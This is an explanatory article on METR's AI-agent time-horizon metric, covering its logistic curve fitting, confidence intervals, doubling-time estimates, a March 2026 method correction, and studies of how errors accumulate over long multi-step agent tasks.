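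It is also hard to choose which record the agents should start from. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 applied later improvements that it remembered from training, and METR discarded the results. Starting from a recent record avoids this problem, but other agents may already have found the easy improvements. An AI set at least one of the records before number 78.

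The trial covered one problem, with a combination of precise scoring and steady progress that is rare in research. The Decoder notes that the trial left out people working with AI and the newest models of that summer, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A person and an AI together could do better than either alone, although METR's own earlier research found that AI tools sometimes slowed developers down.

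If an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves will not cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon. METR would then report the agent's cost for each 1% of improvement, as it now does for people.

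## Turning passes and failures into a time horizon

After deciding which runs count as successes, METR lists each task's human completion time and the share of attempts that passed for each model. It assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and it finds the curve that best fits each model's results.

### The logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues use the logistic curve, a standard choice in statistics for a probability that depends on one quantity:

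p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- t is the length of the task, meaning its human completion time.
- p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task of that length.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.
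- exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

If a task is exactly as long as the horizon h, the difference between the logarithms is zero. Since exp(0) is 1, p is one half for any slope, so h is the 50% horizon.

METR estimates h and β for each model separately and takes t from the human timings. Examiners who use item response theory, a family of methods for scoring tests, instead estimate each question's difficulty from how many people get it right. METR's approach has the advantage that one model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models did.

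Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope β of 0.6. Doubling 15 minutes four times gives 4 hours, so for a 15-minute task, β times the difference is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.4)) = 1 / 1.091, or 92%.

| Task length | Doublings below the horizon | β × doublings | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
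| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This model still completes almost a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon, and it fails one in twelve of the 15-minute tasks.

### How the slope separates the 50% and 80% horizons

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The expression β(log₂ h − log₂ t) then equals ln 4, the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 4 hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. For any success rate p, the horizon is

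t_p = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

With a steep slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon of the same model would be 108 minutes. With a shallow slope of 0.4, it would be only 22 minutes. Two models can therefore share a 50% horizon of 4 hours and differ greatly in how far anyone can rely on them. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 here is about 0.87 in its notation.)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates its 80% horizon at roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope near 0.4.

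The two horizons come from the same fitted curve. According to METR's note on the limits of the method, that curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of the data independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on the rest, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall.

### Fitting the curve

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It does this by giving each result a penalty and finding the curve with the smallest total. The penalty is −ln p for a pass and −ln(1 − p) for a failure, where p is the curve's predicted chance of passing. A failure adds 0.69 to the total if the predicted chance was 50% and 6.9 if it was 99.9%, so a few failures on very easy tasks can change the curve considerably.

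METR multiplies each task's penalty by its usual weight, 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in that task's family. Extra attempts at a task do not increase its weight, because METR enters the task's success rate as a single result. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR found that dropping the weighting changed the horizons by less than 10%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit badly in places, because results at one task length affect the curve at others. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. Its estimated horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it passed no tasks of two to four hours. Those failures pull the fitted curve below the model's actual success rates on somewhat shorter tasks. The 60% has a margin of error of 15 points, so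 the model's real horizon may not have been much longer.

### Where the confidence intervals come from

METR's intervals estimate how much a horizon might have differed if METR had collected other tasks of the same sort. METR can't collect thousands of new suites, so it simulates doing so with a method called the bootstrap.

METR calculates a confidence interval for a time horizon by resampling its data. A computer draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the current suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each task, in the same way. METR fits a new curve to the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. They drew whole families first because treating twenty similar crosswords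 as twenty independent pieces of evidence would make the interval too narrow.

For most models METR has tested, the interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate. It was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, where METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times or any error from assuming a logistic curve.

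Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual horizons, because all the models attempt the same tasks. For example, if the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually hard, every model's horizon comes out too short. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time comes from a straight line that METR fits to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against release date.

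Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which works out to one doubling every 6.3 months. Kwa and colleagues used all 12 leading models of the period and found a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months), with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

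The interval for the trend is much narrower than the intervals for single models, partly because errors shared by all the models, such as slow human timings, don't change the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, but both fitted poorly. Exponential growth (the straight line) accounted for at least 96% of the variation. They did not try to estimate a ceiling, since the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like an exponential. The doubling time also depends on the start date. In its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) got 131 days from models released since 2023 and 89 days from those released since 2024.

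### Claude Opus 4.6 and the correction of March 2026

For a model in the middle of the suite's range, METR has many tasks that the model passes and many longer ones that it fails, so the results limit the estimate of the 50% point both from below and from above. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few long tasks to set a tight upper limit, so its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The estimate then depends heavily on the slope. If a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and has hardly any results on much longer ones, a slope of 0.6 puts its 50% horizon at 5 hours, a slope of 0.5 at nearly 7 hours, and a slope of 0.4 at 11 hours.

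METR's own code had been making the slopes too shallow. It included a regularization term, an extra penalty that grows with the square of β. Statisticians often add such terms to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here, it flattened every curve slightly, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. (A weak model's evidence lies on the other side. If it passes 20% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 12 minutes with a slope of 0.6 but 9 minutes with a slope of 0.5.)

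On 3 March 2026, METR reduced the term until it had no practical effect, without changing the models, tasks or runs. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizons generally rose.

Small changes in the data can have larger effects than this. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

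The March note also reports an experiment in which METR altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Real agents occasionally fail very short tasks, but a steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures there. Fitting those failures requires a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing them lets the curve be steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon.

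METR tried eleven other ways of turning the same results into a horizon. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% even for trivial tasks, another treated failure as a risk present throughout a task, and several made almost no assumption about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. Most methods gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard one, by up to 35%.

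To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, had an even larger effect, cutting the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no memorization. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few RE-Bench research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of problem, and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

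All of these alternatives lie within the 12-hour estimate's interval of 5 to 66 hours, which runs from a long morning to more than a working week. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian found the stretch in which difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. They used two more flexible versions of METR's curve. The simpler one is

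ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of an AI system, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian made it a spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall. All 26 systems share the same f, so the spline is fitted to far more data than it would be if each system had its own.

The fuller version uses item response theory. Each task's difficulty is the sum of the value of f at its length, a shift shared by its family and a shift specific to the task. The method estimates these difficulties from all the systems' results together. It also accounts for how repeated runs tend to agree. In METR's data, all of a system's runs at a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

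Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on task families held back from the fitting, and both beat the straight-line curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of which got new horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from pooling them. The strongest systems have nearly the same curve under all three methods, so the study does little to settle the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6.

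A system's horizon is the task length at which f reaches the difficulty level the system can handle half the time. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability there moves the horizon a long way. Going from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings, but it changes the chance of success at every task length much less than a similar jump elsewhere on the scale does.

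This undermines the claim that every doubling is an equal amount of progress, at least for the GPT-4 generation of models, whose horizons fell in that range. But the study also partly supports METR's graph. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities (α) instead of the horizons, and rescaled them to match METR's scale, the points almost coincided with METR's published values (R² = 0.996).

METR's graph is therefore a good record of ability, in that equal distances on it represent roughly equal gains in the odds of success on a given task. On this reading, the minutes on the vertical axis are unreliable between 2 and 30. The corrected horizons give accurate minutes, but equal multiples of them no longer represent equal gains. Growth is rapid on both readings, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it.

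The data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty levels off again among tasks that take several days, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little change in what the models can do, and a straight-line fit would not show the flat stretch.

### The dispute over 50%

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators concluded that models had become too capable for the test to measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an "arbitrary" success rate of 50%, and that the suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. His larger complaint is that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and a graph based on a 50% success rate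 does not address it.

The statistical reasons to use 50% are that an attempt at that level gives the most information about the horizon, and that it is the only level at which the horizon doesn't depend on the slope. The table shows how slight uncertainty in the slope affects the horizon estimates for a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
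|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 0.6 | 4 hours | 48 minutes | 8 minutes | 71 seconds |
| 0.7 | 4 hours | 61 minutes | 13 minutes | 152 seconds |

The same uncertainty changes the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.7 and the 99% horizon by a factor of 6.

So there is a reason to use 50% when comparing models, but it can still be the wrong level for someone who wants to use them. METR largely agrees with Marcus on this. In its note on limits, it warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Where errors are serious and hard to spot, automating a task may be worthwhile only if the success rate is 98% or more.

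Marcus is also right that the suite still has room to measure 80% horizons, since Opus 4.6's is about 70 minutes, well inside the suite's range. But because that figure comes from the same two-parameter curve, it can double when METR changes the method, so being within range doesn't make it more precise.

The 80% horizon has grown at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days. METR says on its results page that it expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability. This is a reasonable guess, but as Marcus points out, there are no data at 95% or 99%.

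### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, but its whole suite has only 228. If the longest tasks in each band were four times as long as the shortest, covering the suite's range would take about seven bands, or some 2,100 tasks. Even 300 tasks per band would give only a rough estimate, because a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail three of them on average but could easily fail one or five by chance. The tasks have to be varied because a sample of similar tasks might not include the rare kinds of problem that the model fails.

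Judging by the 71 seconds in the table, many of these tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are hard to time. Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings of 50 human attempts that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

Faulty tasks also make it hard to measure horizons at high success rates. A few of them barely change the 50% horizon, but measuring the 99% horizon requires that far fewer than one task in a hundred be faulty. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

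## Chained steps and how errors accumulate

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, but it might be possible to estimate one for tasks made of many steps. If a single error spoils the result, an agent's success rate on the whole task can be calculated from its success rate on one step, which is much easier to measure. Real agents' success rates differ from the calculated ones, sometimes by a wide margin.

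### Independent steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs an error. Its chance of getting n steps right in a row is then

P(n) = pⁿ

and the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 80% | Steps at 50% |
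|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the formula behind the 37%, which people often cite as a reason AI can't do long tasks. Scores on short problems can level off while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the chains an agent can complete ten times as long, even though it looks like a small gain on a saturated benchmark.

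### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore replaced the number of steps with human completion time. He proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of work as a person would do it. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

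S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The exponential curve S(t) = 2^(−t/h) has no separate slope parameter, unlike METR's logistic curve, so the 50% horizon h determines all the others. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

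Ord drew these curves over METR's first results and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted roughly as well as the logistic curves despite having one fewer adjustable parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise.

The model fitted people less well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the model's value for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different ability.

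### The test on Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. METR's fitted curve puts it at roughly 70 minutes. For 70-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts a 7% failure rate, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

Other models deviate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. A reader of the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted in a comment that the model passed only a quarter of tasks of 2 to 4 hours, but about half of those of 4 to 16 hours. Both groups contained few tasks, but if human time were all that mattered, the model should have done worse on the longer ones.

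The test is less decisive than the gap between 70 minutes and 3.9 hours suggests. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fitting a different but reasonable curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon or cut its 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, almost exactly what Ord predicted. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the ratio rose to about a quarter, so much of the discrepancy comes from occasional failures on very short tasks.

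### How a mixture of tasks flattens the curve

Even if every task had a constant failure rate, the average success rate over many tasks could follow a quite different curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 45 hours on the 60% of tasks that suit it and 75 minutes on the other 40%. The table compares its average success rate with that of an agent whose half-life is 12 hours on every task.

| Task length | Tasks that suit the agent | Tasks that don't | Average | Single half-life |
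|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.6% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 94% | 11% | 61% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 83% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 69% | 0% | 41% | 25% |

This imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, like Opus 4.6. As tasks get longer, its average success rate drops quickly at first, because it soon fails on the tasks that don't suit it. Beyond a few hours, nearly all its successes are on tasks that do suit it, and its success rate on those falls slowly.

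In the extreme case, the agent always passes some tasks and can never pass the others. Length then makes no difference within either group, and the average success rate falls only because impossible tasks become more common as tasks get longer. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results near its horizon come close to this.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. He gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026 after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

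S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. With k = 1 the rate is constant, and the curve is Ord's. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which would be about 1.8 hours for Opus 4.6.

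Ord's retraction, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Ord adds that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. So the shortcut of calculating the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon doesn't work, because the result depends on which curve is used, and the data can't determine which is right.

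The conclusion about falling failure rates may not hold either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a logistic curve can arise entirely from a mix of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's curve meets that condition. The same curve could even arise from tasks on which the risk of failure rises from start to finish, if the tasks differ enough from one another.

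Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task once, because either way the agent has to work for two hours without failing. The horizon for passing two runs out of two should then be half the ordinary horizon, and the horizon for four out of four should be a quarter of it. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. This could be because an agent's runs on a task mostly end the same way, or because the risk of failure rises during a task.

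In Zhao's analysis, the repeated runs don't show a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models tested on METR's first suite, they suggest a rising one. On the newer suite, that result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, including that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task.

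### Recovery from errors

An agent can make an error and still pass if it fixes the error, for example by running its script, noticing that the dates are in the wrong order and correcting them. The half-life model leaves out such repairs because it treats the first failure as the end of the attempt. Suppose an agent makes errors on 2% of steps. If every error were fatal, its success rate would fall to 50% at 34 steps. If it repaired three out of four errors, only 0.5% of steps would leave an unrepaired error, and the 50% point would move to 138 steps, so a horizon calculated from step accuracy alone would be too short by a factor of about four.

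The share of errors that agents repair depends on the work. When a program crashes, the agent learns about the mistake immediately, but it may never learn that it sent a message to the wrong colleague. Some errors also can't be undone. If agents repaired the same share everywhere, success would still follow a half-life curve, with a longer half-life. Because the share varies, recovery adds to the differences between tasks, which flatten the average curve.

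Wang and colleagues' study of agent failures, which includes the case of the renamed chat account, offers some evidence on why recovery fails. They examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The original fault entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it.

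These figures come only from failed runs, so they can't show how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed. Anthropic's Claude annotated the records and rated its own confidence as medium or low for more than half of them.

### Errors that lead to more errors

To study chained steps separately from differences between tasks, Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is equally easy. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of five-letter words. At each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

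The researchers tested seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the success rate of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the chain went on.

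The models might have struggled because the conversation grew longer, or because their own earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length did some harm. But accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a record full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

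Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, got worse after a faulty one. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but training them to reason before they answer worked. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm.

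In another experiment, researchers gave 2025 models many words at once and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%. That difference would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, yet GPT-5's list was five times as long. A sum is a weak example of a chain, however, because a model could add up parts of the list separately.

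In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) used a task closer to an agent's usual work. The agent follows a hidden trail of nodes and must inspect each node to find the next. Mittal tested nine models, all of them older or small. The table shows four of them, along with the success rate predicted for 16 steps if the failure rate per step is constant, which is the square of the success rate at 8 steps.

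| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The first three did much worse at 16 steps than a constant failure rate predicts. Across all the long chains in the study, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. These curves are steeper than the half-life model's, while METR's are flatter, probably because the steps of a controlled chain are all alike, so no mix of easy and hard tasks masks the rising error rate.

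To test whether conversation length caused the decline in success, Mittal also gave models a shortened history, and success fell faster than before. Sinha and colleagues had found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning. The two results are compatible, because a history contains both the agent's mistakes and information it still needs, and the effect of cutting it depends on which is removed. Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are unreliable, because they give a 42% success rate over eight steps from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

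Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more varied work in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collecting more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as a permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. As tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of failures. A language model assigned the causes, and it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 40 runs. Joined tasks are long in METR's sense only if the parts affect one another, as when a robot stacking one set of blocks can knock over another set.

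### Vending-Bench

The chains so far have a last step and a correct result, whereas Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, is a continuing simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and is scored on the money it makes. Each decision depends on earlier ones. To decide whether to reorder, for example, the agent has to know what it has already ordered and when that will arrive.

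Every model in the original tests had runs that went off course. Wang and colleagues attribute this to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and repeated loops. An agent that thinks a delivery has arrived when it hasn't may try to sell goods it doesn't have, then make further decisions based on the poor sales. This looks much more like errors accumulating than a constant chance of sudden failure.

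The half-life formula doesn't apply here because the business has no point at which it has succeeded. An agent can lose a week's sales and earn them back, or do well for months and then stop placing orders. Two agents can finish with the same balance for different reasons, so reports should include when each run went off course and whether it recovered, along with the final balance. A high balance shows that an agent can stay coherent over a very long run, but it doesn't give a time horizon because there is no task of known length to complete.

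### Designing a chain

A test of how errors accumulate should vary the length of the chain while keeping the difficulty of each step constant. The dictionary task does this exactly, but it is harder to do with realistic work because a longer project usually also contains harder parts. Zhao suggests giving agents progressively longer parts of the same task, starting with the first part, and repeating the runs at every length. The designer should count the steps the task requires rather than the steps the agent takes.

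The designer also needs checkpoints, where a program can confirm that the work so far is correct. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the median gap between a fault and its visible effect was two thirds of the run, so a grade at the end gives little indication of where the fault occurred. Multi-step cyber exercises use such checkpoints. Checkpoints should test the state of the work rather than how the agent reached it, because a good agent may find a route that the designer didn't think of. Scores for partial completion should appear alongside the full pass rate, not replace it. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulation where an AI assistant guides a person through household tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 met 54.8% of the objectives on average but completed only 41.7% of the tasks.

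An evaluator can report how often runs that pass one checkpoint also pass the next, which shows where runs fail most often. For example, if a task has five stages and 90% of the runs that reach each stage pass it, except at the third, where only 60% do, about 39% of runs pass all five. The average pass rate of 84% per stage would not show that the third stage is harder than the others.

These conditional rates can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes each stage 99% of the time on half the tasks and 70% of the time on the other half. At the first stage, 84.5% of runs pass. Of the runs that pass the first four stages, 93% also pass the fifth, because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed. The agent seems to improve from stage to stage, even though its chance of passing each stage of a given task stays the same.

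Restarting every run from a correct intermediate state removes this illusion. The evaluator gives the agent a correct version of the work through stage four, even on tasks where it failed earlier, and measures how often it passes stage five. In the example, the pass rate would be 84.5%, the same as at the first stage. If agents do well after a restart but badly when they continue from their own work, inherited errors are the problem. If they do badly either way, the stage is hard for them. A third set of runs, which start from a state with a known error, measures how often the agent recovers.

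A restart has to correct everything that carries the error. In the study by Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A restart therefore needs correct versions of the files, the agent's notes and plan, and any outside records the agent changed.

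## What the software measurements show, 2019 to 2026

METR has estimated time horizons for more than 30 models, and the longest has risen from 2 seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the series records progress in those fields. METR has changed its tasks and code, and the values it published at different times can differ even for the same model.

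### METR's series

The table lists models that were the most capable, or close to it, when they were released. Most values from before March 2026 come from METR's announcement comparing its first suite with suite 1.1. METR then corrected its curve-fitting, so values from after the correction have their own columns. Several of the later values are rounded figures that Lee gave in April.

| Model | Released | First suite: 50% (95% interval) | First suite: 80% | Suite 1.1, before March 2026: 50% (95% interval) | Suite 1.1, after March 2026: 50% (95% interval) | Suite 1.1, after March 2026: 80% |
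|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 s | under 1 s | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 s | 2 s | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s | 10 s | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 1 min | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 4 min | – |
| GPT-4, later version | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 1 min | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 6.4 min | – | 4 min | – | – |
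| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39 min | – | – | 40 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 15 min | 60 min (32–106) | – | – |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 20 min | 121 min (74–201) | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 25 min | 214 min (117–480) | 3 h | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 min (81–411) | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 27 min | 320 min (170–729) | – | – |
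| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | – | – | – | about 6 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | – | 14.5 h | 12 h (5–66 h) | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | early 2026 | – | – | – | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The change of suite alone raised GPT-5's result from 138 to 214 minutes, or 0.6 of a doubling. At the pace of recent years, a gain of that size takes more than two months, so a reader who compares an old value for one model with a new value for another can easily mistake the effect of the new suite for progress.

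The added tasks narrowed the intervals for strong models, but the improvement did not last. On suite 1.1, the upper end of the interval was 4.3 times the lower end for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13 times the lower end for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about three months later.

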